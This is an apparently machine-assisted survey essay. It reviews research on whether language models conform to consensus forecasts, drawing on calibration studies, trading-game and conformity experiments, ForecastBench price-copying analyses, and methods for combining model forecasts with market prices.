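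Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look alike on this scale. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. In their own sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest included dozens of less common comparisons. The sharpening formula would produce this pattern of one dominant answer and many rare ones, but people asked for a metaphor about time might also mostly say "river", and neither team collected human answers for comparison.

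### A narrow choice of words can still carry a 10% forecast

None of this proves that a model will understate the chance of a recession. Unlike a story, a forecast can express several possibilities in a single number. A model that always answers "10%" has no variety in its answers, but it could still be perfectly calibrated.

The effect of sharpening depends on how the forecaster gets a probability from the model. One method is to ask "Will there be a recession?" many times and use the share of yes answers as the forecast. If 10% of the base model's answers would be yes, the sharpening in the example cuts the forecast to 1.2%.

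Most forecasting systems instead ask for a number, and then sharpening favors the number the model already gives most often. Suppose a base model answers 12%, the consensus chance of a recession, nine times in ten, and 40% the rest of the time. After the same sharpening, it answers 40% only 1.2% of the time, and its average forecast falls from 14.8% to 12.3%. The model now rarely gives the unusual forecast, though it still doesn't rule out a recession. Averaging several runs would no longer help much, because the chance that at least one of eight runs gives 40% falls from 57% to 9%.

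This second effect is closer to herding, but it requires 12% to be the most typical answer in that context, which the theory doesn't guarantee. If the model usually writes "10–15%" for uncertain events, it may favor a conventional-sounding number unrelated to the consensus.

Asking a model for several answers and their probabilities can restore much of the lost variety. In the Tulu 3 experiment, this kind of prompt kept the diversity score at about 15%, compared with 5.3% for a direct request after DPO. The probabilities may add little, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all possible answers worked about as well or better. In both cases, the model could still give minority answers after training if it was prompted differently. A forecasting system that asks for several scenarios might therefore find a recession case that a direct question would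 miss.

### Calibration before and after preference training

Pretraining encourages base models to be well calibrated. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it assigns 70% probability to its top answer. Lowering that probability would reduce its prediction loss, so training should teach it to do so if the correction is easy to learn. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this by sampling many answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruct models often were not. Base models were also poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step, perhaps because a model can't predict its answer before it has worked through the problem.

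Most of these tests use questions whose answers people already know. When a model is trained on a 2007 article about the prospects for 2008, its loss depends on how well it predicts the author's words, and not directly on whether it predicts the crash that followed. A base model could therefore be well calibrated about capitals and chemistry but still repeat the forecasting errors of the people whose writing it was trained on.

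OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a model released in 2023, is the usual early evidence that later training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and preference feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured the average gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy, taking confidence first from the probabilities the model gave to the four options and then from the percentages it stated when asked about each option in turn.

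| Model | Gap in answer probabilities: base | Instruct | Gap in stated percentages: base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 17 | 35 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 11 | 17 | 41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 24 | 45 | 65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 14 | 40 | 68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 42 | 46 | 71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 25 | 52 | 68 |

*Gaps in percentage points; lower is better. The instruct models used their normal chat format.*

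The stated percentages matter most here because they address the objection that a model can always write "10%" for a doubtful answer. All six models could do that, and all six did it worse after the second stage of training. A model that gave 90% to every option would have a gap of 65 points, because only 25% of the options are correct. Four of the six instruct models did about that badly or worse.

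But these models were too confident in whatever answer appeared as their own, which isn't the same as a bias toward the consensus. Attributing the same answer to the user lowered the models' stated confidence by 18 points on average. If the answer were "there will be a recession", this overconfidence would raise the forecast probability of a recession.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of preference feedback from those of supervised fine-tuning. Some evidence points to preference feedback. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. Quizzes are a poor substitute for forecasts, however, and researchers have since compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 on series that grow quickly and then break.

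The damage may be partly reversible. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern of internal activity linked to confidence in base models. Adding that pattern to the instruct versions changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested. The instruct models may therefore retain useful information about their own uncertainty that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

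### What models absorbed from economists

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models absorb professional opinion. Gürdal and Torul gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek 885 statements about economics that the Clark Center had put to panels of leading academic economists between 2011 and January 2026. The models chose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", without seeing the economists' 45,983 responses. Individual models matched the economists' most common answer 45% to 65% of the time.

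The models chose "strongly agree" in only 0.1% of cases, against 13.1% for the economists. They chose a plain "agree" 59.9% of the time, against the economists' 33.3%. They weren't simply more cautious, since they chose "uncertain" less often and reported more confidence, averaging 7.5 out of 10 against 5.8. Gürdal and Torul think preference feedback is the most plausible reason for the missing strong answers, but they didn't test any base models, so they can't say at which stage of training the pattern arose.

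Thirteen of the 15 models agreed significantly more with Nobel laureates than with other economists who answered the same question. The effect ranged from 0.7 to 3 percentage points. Gürdal and Torul suggest that the training text gives extra weight to prominent economists, which is plausible because newspapers often quote laureates. But laureates may also side with the majority of the panel more often than their colleagues do. A model that had learned only the majority view would then agree more with laureates, even if its training text included nothing they wrote.

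The models also agreed less with more confident economists. For each extra point of confidence an economist reported, the chance of a match fell by 1.85 percentage points on average, and the effect was significant for every model. Confident economists on these panels tended to hold minority views. Someone who calls a recession early is also likely to be a confident dissenter, so this result is more relevant to turning points than the Nobel premium. It doesn't show that the models were wrong to disagree, because the study treats the most common answer as correct and most of the statements have no later outcome to check.

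Pairs of models gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with 39% for pairs of economists. On the most contested questions, the figures were 61% and 31%. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company, so their forecasting errors may be correlated too.

Part of this gap arises because the researchers set every model to temperature zero, which makes it give its most likely answer. Suppose 60% of economists agree with a statement and 40% disagree, and every model has learned exactly that split. Two economists chosen at random will give the same answer 52% of the time, but all the models will say "agree". The models could therefore give unanimous answers even if they had learned every minority view in proportion.

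Gürdal and Torul also tested whether the models were remembering published opinion. If they were, their errors should be larger on questions that appeared after their training data ended. The average error of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale, a statistically significant change. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant change. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have partly remembered the answers, but the later questions could also have been harder for it, and both models are now old. Even a model with no memory of the panel's answers could agree with most economists because it had learned the same arguments from the same textbooks.

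## Laboratory tests of herding by language models

Laboratory experiments can separate copying from independent agreement, because the experimenter controls both the information a model is given and what it is shown of others' choices. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that language models herded less than finance professionals in a trading game. In other experiments, models often changed their answers to agree with a group.

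### The trading game

Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran the original game with 32 finance professionals in London and published the results in 2009. Participants trade in groups of eight. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader can receive a private signal that is right 70% of the time: white suggests that the asset is worth 100, and blue suggests 0. Everyone sees the earlier trades and the current price. In each round, all the traders state whether they would buy, sell or stay out after each signal. A computer then picks one trader, reveals that trader's signal and carries out the choice the trader stated for it.

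A trader who would buy after either signal is ignoring the signal, which Hansen and Lee call cascade trading. Asking about both signals reveals this. They count cascade trading as herding if it follows the majority of earlier trades and as contrarian if it goes against that majority.

In one version of the game, a computerized market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value given all the trades so far. Since the asset pays 0 or 100, the price is also the percentage chance that it pays 100, like the price of a contract on a prediction market. After two purchases, the price is 84.5. A white signal would then raise a trader's expected value to 92.7, and a blue one would lower it to 70. The price always lies between these two values, so traders should always follow their own signals.

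In another version, herding is sometimes the most profitable strategy. The market maker thinks that the earlier traders probably had no information and so moves the price slowly, but traders with a signal know that the others were probably informed too. In one round, the price was only 62 after four purchases and one sale. The asset's expected value was 96 after a white signal and 83 after a blue one, so the best choice was to buy either way.

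### What the models did

Hansen and Lee gave the game's instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The table shows the average of the four models next to the original human results, as reported in their later draft (2026).

| Decision | People, accurate price | Models, accurate price | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, whichever it is | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
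| Follow one signal, stay out after the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade after either signal (cascade) | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Stay out after either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

All of the models' cascades were contrarian, so none followed the majority. But Hansen and Lee estimate from simulations that the professionals didn't herd much either, following the majority regardless of their signal in about 5% of decisions with the accurate price and 6% with the slow one. The models and the professionals therefore differed less in herding than in cascades.

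The models also differed widely from one another. With the accurate price, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions, but Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in only 37% and 38%, less often than the professionals. Both often did not trade after one of the signals.

### Too little weight on other traders

The models avoided herding partly because they ignored useful information. Hansen and Lee asked the models to explain each decision briefly and used Claude 3.7 to classify the explanations. In about 63% of them, the model worked out the asset's value from its private signal alone. An explanation may not match how a model reached its decision, but these explanations were consistent with the trades.

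In one round the price had fallen to 15.52, so the asset had about a 15.5% chance of being worth 100. One model wrote that it would buy even after a blue signal, because blue implied an expected value of 30. But 30 is correct only if the chance was 50% before the signal. A blue signal lowers a 15.5% chance to 7.3%. The model effectively gave no weight to an accurate crowd price.

The same thing happened in a third version, in which the price stays at 50 whatever anyone does, a setting close to that of the 1992 cascade models. The language models herded too little in this version, following their own signals in 99.7% of decisions although following the majority would have been more profitable in about 38%.

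Hansen and Lee then added a line to the prompt to tell the models when it was optimal to "follow the herd". In the slow-price version, the models now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0 lire, the game's currency. The real gain was probably smaller, because the payoff formula treats every trade as new evidence, even trades by models that ignored their signals. Nova Pro never herded, even with the advice. Because the prompt included the best action, the test shows whether models follow advice, not whether they can work out for themselves when to follow a crowd.

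The models behaved almost the same whether a lira was worth nothing or a million pounds, which suggests that they lack at least the financial motive that helps shape human forecasts.

### Red for good news

The color of the signals affected how often the models followed them. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions in the slow-price version. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colors, the share fell to 50.8%, even though the instructions stated what each color meant. Claude 3.5 went against its signal in every decision. Llama 3 often bought after either signal, and in some of its explanations it treated a green signal as encouraging even though green now meant bad news. Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

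These mistakes are relevant to regime changes, when a familiar indicator can stop meaning what it used to. A model might keep reading the indicator the old way even when given the correct interpretation. Claude 3.7's result suggests that better reasoning can fix the problem, at least when the prompt explicitly states the new meaning.

### Giving up an answer to agree with a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied conformity by asking people to match the lengths of lines after actors had all given the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports similar tests on 12 open models, using line lengths, science questions and logic problems. Each model saw seven other participants agree on a wrong answer. The models switched from the answer they had given alone to the group's in 13.3% of trials, compared with about 32% in classic experiments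 on people. Asking the models to reason step by step cut their rate to 6.7%.

The majority's group label also mattered, even when it carried no information. When a model was in "Group Blue" and the wrong majority was in "Group Green", conformity fell to 4.2%. A single dissenter with the correct answer made no clear difference if they were in the same group as the majority. In Asch's experiments, one dissenter who gave the correct answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. If the models' result carries over to forecasting, showing a model one dissenting economist's forecast may not do much to stop it from following the consensus.

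Newer models defer much more when several answers are plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 and 4 generations. Each model filled in a missing word in a sentence 100 times to measure how often it chose each word. It then chose between words, first alone and then after seeing that other participants had all picked the one it had chosen less often.

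| The group's word | Average increase in how often models chose it, with ten others |
|---|---|
| One the model had sometimes written itself | 49 points |
| One it had never written, close in meaning to its favorite | 30 points |
| One it had never written, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| One it had never written, far in meaning | 0 points |

One other participant produced a 22-point shift toward a word the model had itself sometimes written. With ten other participants, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

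A consensus forecast is almost always plausible, so it belongs near the top of this table. But several words can fit a sentence equally well, and accepting other people's choice between them isn't irrational. The experiment therefore measures how far models move, but not whether they move too far.

To test whether a model follows advice too readily, an experiment needs a standard for how much weight the advice should get. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with an ideal Bayesian observer, which gives each piece of evidence its correct weight. On questions about latitude, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o gave too much weight to another model's advice when it contradicted their first answer. They were also more likely to keep that answer if they could see it. Asking a forecasting system to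 write down its own estimate before it looks up the crowd price might therefore reduce copying, though the system might then revise its estimate too little.

### Popularity that feeds on itself

In those experiments the researchers invented the group's answers. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let the models create the consensus themselves. They adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people could see how often others had downloaded unfamiliar songs. Copies of a model, each with an assigned personality and taste in music, took turns choosing four titles from a list of 48. They read those songs' lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some copies worked alone, while others saw how many recommendations each song already had.

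When they saw the counts, all 13 models moved away from the choices they had made alone. On average, their recommendations moved about nine times as far as people's choices had in the original experiment, or four times as far when the list also ranked songs by popularity. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved back toward the songs that people preferred when choosing alone, but the models showed no consistent correction. Reasoning models and models that scored higher on general ability tests herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level of herding when the list ranked the songs.

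The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to music and downloaded it, while the models read lyrics. There was also no correct answer and no private signal of known accuracy. The models could judge only the songs they chose to read, and popularity influenced that choice. Forecasting systems that search the web face a similar problem. If articles repeating the consensus rank highest in a search, a system may never read the evidence against it.

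*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar cascades among models that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. Measuring how one model responded to different numbers of shares was enough to predict how far a post would spread.

### Deciding whether to leave a fund

A run on a fund is a turning point that investors can cause by expecting it. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated one with DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. Thirty of a fund's 50 investors choose whether to redeem their shares for 1 now or stay. If W others redeem, staying pays

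2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. The factor of 1.25 reflects the extra assets the fund must sell to pay those who leave. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else leaves, exactly 1 when 20 others do, and 0.79 when all 29 do. Below 0.5 everyone should leave, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

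Each investor was a separate copy of the model with the same prompt, at a temperature of zero. The copies all agreed when one choice was clearly best, but split in the middle range. Some expected the others to stay, some assumed each of the others was equally likely to stay or leave, and some prepared for the worst. Anand and colleagues then hid θ and gave each copy a slightly different private estimate of it. All the copies now expected the others to leave if their estimates were below some cutoff, and redemptions closely matched the theoretical prediction.

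This result shows that copies of one model can disagree, even with identical information, when the right choice depends on what others will do. The experiment doesn't test imitation, because the investors couldn't see each other's choices. The agreement in the private-signal version is harder to interpret because the model may have been applying a known solution. That version is a standard problem in game theory, and the model sometimes named the theory in its reasoning.

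Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a simple method that learns by trial and error. When the fund could default and pay nothing, the algorithm learned to leave even in cases where staying paid more on average. Each default lowered its estimate of the value of staying, and because it gradually stopped experimenting, it had few chances to correct that estimate. The language model reasoned about average payoffs, and the possibility of default hardly changed its behavior. Training on outcomes can therefore make a forecaster give too much weight to rare losses.

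### Why the results differ

In the trading game, the prompt states exactly how reliable a model's private evidence is, so turning a signal into an answer takes one line of arithmetic. Learning from the other traders is harder, because the model has to infer what each of them saw. In the conformity experiments, the group's answer is already in the form the model has to give, so the model can simply copy it. A forecaster who sees a crowd price of 12% can similarly copy the price, but has to judge how reliable the news is, because articles don't come with a stated accuracy of 70%.

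A forecaster who reads only public news may have no private signal, in which case agreeing with the crowd is usually justified. The forecaster's own interpretation of the news can serve as a private signal, but nobody knows in advance how accurate it is. The low rate of herding in the trading game is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a crowd price and news articles.

Language models may act against even a precise signal when everything else they read contradicts it. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had language models trade an asset after showing them its fair value and eight pieces of market commentary. When the commentary was mixed, every order the models placed pushed the price toward fair value. When all eight comments said that the fair value was 25% to 30% too high, the share of such orders fell to 68% for Gemini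 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so some of the drop may have come from the models following instructions.

Most of these experiments require the model to make a choice, and none require it to estimate the probability of a real event. A small change in a model's belief can change its choice. For example, if its estimate of the chance of recession rose from 45% to 55%, its answer to "Will there be a recession?" could change from no to yes.

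The trading game also leaves out rare events, since the asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. At the start of the game, a model would be right to treat a 70% accurate signal as a 70% chance. But for an event as rare as a recession, the same signal would leave the chance well below 50%. A model that ignored the base rate would raise too many false alarms, the opposite of the economists' record.

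*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, concludes that the evidence on herding is mixed and that nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live markets.

Hansen and Lee's four models are also old, dating from 2024 and early 2025. Later experiments suggest that more capable models, and models that reason before answering, are less likely to follow a crowd. But the newest models in these studies still moved a long way toward a group's answer when they found it plausible.

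## What benchmarks show when models can see the crowd's forecast

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's contest, shows its entrants the crowd price on half of its questions. On those questions, most entrants have scored no better than if they had copied the price. Other studies find that a model's own forecast can still contain information that the price lacks, especially when few people are trading.

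### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench publishes 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from public data series on subjects such as armed conflict, interest rates and stock prices. One of these dataset questions asked whether the Philippines would see more riots than its recent average. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

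*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes two leaderboards. On the baseline leaderboard, models get no crowd prices and no tools. On the tournament leaderboard, entrants may use web search, extra training or several models at once, and the prompt for each market question includes the crowd price. That price is usually about ten days old by the time forecasts are due.

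Raw Brier scores would favor forecasters who happened to get easy questions, so the Institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions in the tournament, the estimate is the Brier score of the crowd price on the due date. If that price was 20% and the event happened, the market's Brier score is 0.64. A forecaster who said 30% scores 0.49, for an adjusted score of −0.15. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty and the forecasters' skill together.

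The published index for market questions is

100 × (1 − √(A + C))

where A is the forecaster's average adjusted score and C is the average difficulty of all the market questions, about 0.077 in August 2026. An entrant's overall score is the average of its market and dataset indexes.

### Parity with superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the leading systems differed from superforecasters in overall accuracy. For each system it calculated a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None was below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting equal accuracy.

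A high p-value doesn't prove equality, because a noisy comparison can also produce one. The Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead because the uncertainty ranges overlap. It adds that rankings may shift as more questions resolve.

The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Good Judgment objects that they worked largely alone, when superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts and teams do better than individuals. The Institute planned a new round for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December. Alexander, who had recently talked with people there, still cited the July result on November 19. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals finished ahead of the best bots in a separate contest on Metaculus, but the margin was not statistically significant.

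Copying the crowd can't fully explain the models' parity with superforecasters, because dataset questions come with no crowd forecast, and in early results 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on them. But the Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgment in some ways, because they often concern novel, one-off events. Cassi's system had just become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too.

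### The score for copying the price

In October 2025 GPT-4.5 had the best market score of any model, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly copying the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point. The exact matches and small median difference are stronger evidence of copying than the correlation, because a model that halved every price would have a correlation of 1.

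In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by copying every price. Copying the price from the due date gives an adjusted score of zero, by definition, and an index of 72.26. But entrants are shown an older, less accurate price. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price had 0.0767. Copying the older price would therefore give an index of about 70.93.

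| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

*Figures for August 2026, from Dominus's analysis; higher is better.*

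The Institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Seeing the price raised the index by a median of about 16 points, and it helped in 29 of 30 runs. But the models still scored below a forecaster that simply copied the price, so their departures from it lowered their scores on average.

Seeing the market price appears to improve models' forecasts, but estimates of how much differ. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, examined 46 matched pairs from the July 2024 round and found that the price improved Brier scores by a median of 0.033. Dominus's figures, which cover many later rounds, imply an improvement of about 0.13.

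Index scores from different question sets or dates aren't comparable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives a copier an index of about 81.5 on the paper's own selection of ForecastBench questions. The superforecasters' index was 80.3 in April 2026, when Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* compared it with 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' index was 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the pool of market questions had become harder. This raised C by 37% and lowered everyone's index. It doesn't explain why Cassi's system passed the superforecasters, because the same C applies to every entrant.

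### Whether any entrant beats the market

Dominus tested 527 entrants that had at least 50 resolved market questions each, using a data set of 423,396 forecasts. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

The correction matters because, with so many entrants, a few will look good by luck. About 90 entrants were not clearly worse than the market. If all 90 were exactly as accurate as the market, about two would look significantly better by chance. The two that did were Cassi's system, with an adjusted score of −0.0220, and the superforecasters, with −0.0173.

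Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark has used as its human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out because it had already topped the same leaderboard.

The test behind the figure of 442 used the benchmark's adjusted score, which compares entrants with the price ten days after the one they were shown. Dominus incorrectly describes them as losing to the shown price. An entrant that copied the shown price would be about 0.0076 behind on average, and with enough questions it could count as significantly worse. Measured against the shown price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard (75%) scored no better than copying it would have.

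### Why resemblance doesn't prove copying

About half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. If the price of an event is 2%, a competent forecaster who has never seen the price may well say 2% too. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market, but Dominus warns that this doesn't show how the entrants produced their forecasts. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, and a system with web search might look up a newer price.

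The superforecasters also saw the market prices. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right", which could reflect deference to the market or a separate analysis that reached the same number.

Comparing the same model with and without the price is a better test. In the matched pairs from July 2024, all 17 model families moved closer to the price when they saw it, by a median of 7.7 percentage points. Their accuracy also improved, so much of the movement was justified. To show herding, a study would have to find that the models gave up useful information when they moved.

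### The Federal Reserve test

The Financial Times compared how well an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The test started in November 2024 and was a backtest, meaning it used past decisions and withheld later information. The AI system was about as accurate as the market, according to Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts.

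The system's written reasoning suggests why. For the April 2026 meeting, it reported that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, its listed starting points were Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which converts futures prices into probabilities. The Financial Times concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong.

Good Judgment contrasts this with the superforecasters, who held at 100% for a rate cut in September 2025. The market was in the low 90s, and the AI system fell below 90% before returning to the consensus. The Fed did cut, so the superforecasters won this comparison, but narrowly. If the market was at 92% and the AI system at 88%, their Brier scores would be 0.0064 and 0.0144, against 0 for the superforecasters. For a time the AI system was further from the right answer than the market was, so it wasn't simply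 repeating the price.

The superforecasters also have the better record on Fed decisions over longer periods. Good Judgment's *Featured > Monetary Policy Radar* quotes Joel Suss, a Financial Times data journalist, who found that they beat futures markets in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to that point. Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* reports that their advantage averaged 30% in 2024–2025. However, the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, and many of its decisions are widely expected.

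Good Judgment gives an example from 2023. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, futures traders became much more confident that the Fed would stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Fed had given no such signal, and they were right. A forecaster who followed the market would have predicted a turning point that did not come.

An AI system can use a market price as one input and still give it less weight when alarming news moves the market, so Good Judgment goes too far in concluding that a system anchored to market trackers cannot resist such a swing. The backtest began more than a year after the bank failed, so it offers no evidence of what an AI system would have done at the time.

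### Where models compete best with the market

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) withheld the market price from models and tested when they could match it. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, forecast 150 questions from the prediction market Kalshi at five points between each market's opening and close, both with and without web search.

Lee and colleagues used the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A positive value means that the model beat the market. With web search, four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, led by Claude Opus 4.5 at +0.167. Just before the close, when traders had absorbed months of news, all ten did far worse than the market, and Claude's score was −0.829.

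The models also did better when the market was uncertain. The table's last column covers cases where Claude's forecast was more than 20 points from the price.

| Market price | Claude's skill score | Claude's wins when it strongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | +0.301 | 80.9% of 68 cases |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | +0.074 | 65.4% of 52 cases |
| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | −0.188 | not reported |
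| Below 10% or above 90% | −0.692 | 19.8% of 81 cases |

Seven of the ten models beat the market on questions priced near 50%, and none did on those priced near 0% or 100%. Dominus found a similar pattern on ForecastBench, where entrants did best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%.

The skill score exaggerates the models' failures when the market is nearly certain. If the market price is 2%, the model's forecast is 10%, and the event doesn't happen, the model's Brier score is only 0.01, but that is 25 times the market's.

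The early success may be partly an artifact. Lee and colleagues kept only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. But half of the markets were open for 89 days or more, and some for most of a year. A model forecasting from a market's first day may have been trained on news that traders didn't yet have. This would help models most at the opening, which is when they did best. The study also gives no margins of error, and each market appears five times.

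The results by subject are more encouraging for recession forecasting. With search, Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro beat the market on macroeconomic questions, and search helped all ten models on those questions. Every model lost to the market on questions about politics and financial markets. On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search, scoring −0.005, but scored −0.484 with search.

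### How a weaker forecast can improve a stronger one

A model doesn't have to beat the market to be useful. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, set out the condition. Let g be the market's forecast, f the model's and y the outcome. A combined forecast moves some fraction λ of the way from the market to the model:

h = g + λ(f − g)

Write e = g − y for the market's error and d = f − g for the model's disagreement with it. The expected Brier score of the combined forecast is

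E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

The expected squared error is lowest when λ = −E[de]/E[d²], and the improvement over the market alone is (E[de])²/E[d²]. The model therefore helps if it tends to be below the market when the market is too high and above it when the market is too low. λ can also be negative, which means moving away from a model that is reliably wrong.

Suppose the market gives every question a 20% chance, but the true chance is 10% for half of them and 30% for the other half. A model's forecasts separate the two halves but are too extreme, at 0% and 60%. The market's expected Brier score is 0.16 and the model's is 0.20, which is 25% worse. But the best weight on the model, λ, is 0.3, which gives combined forecasts of 14% and 32% and a score of 0.151. A forecaster who discarded the model because it was less accurate than the market would lose that improvement.

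Results on real data are similar. Tiwari and colleagues tested four open models on 4,974 resolved questions from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and data series. The models had neither web search nor the existing forecasts. The best model's Brier score was 24.94% worse than that of the existing forecasts after a statistical correction to those forecasts. Combining all four models with the existing forecast improved its score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The weights for this combination came only from questions that had already resolved.

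The improvement was close to zero on Polymarket, the busiest market, but clear on Manifold, INFER (a crowd forecasting platform) and US economic data. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had set aside, the gain was about the same size but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The models made all their forecasts after the events, so some knowledge of the outcomes could have leaked in despite a 31-day gap between each model's training cutoff and the forecast date.

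*AIA Forecaster* reports a related result for a system that does search. On a set of heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the market price. The best mix of the two put about a third of the weight on the system and was more accurate than either alone.

Vaticinus Research reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It first predicted outcomes from the market price alone, then added a model's forecast and measured how much the log score improved. Averaged over hundreds of configurations of models from 2023 to 2026, the improvement was about 0.001, equivalent to multiplying the probability assigned to the actual outcome by 1.001. Newer models did no better than older ones. For superforecasters the improvement was about 0.09, or a factor of 1.09, though that figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions in a single round.

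The studies' results differ less than their headlines suggest. Vaticinus Research tested models one at a time and mostly without research tools, while Tiwari and colleagues pooled four models and fitted separate weights for each source of questions. Their 3.35% reduction in the Brier score is only 0.0025 in absolute terms. The outside systems in the ForecastBench data, many of which use search, added somewhat more than the standard models, but the difference depended heavily on one round.

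### When following the price would hide a turning point

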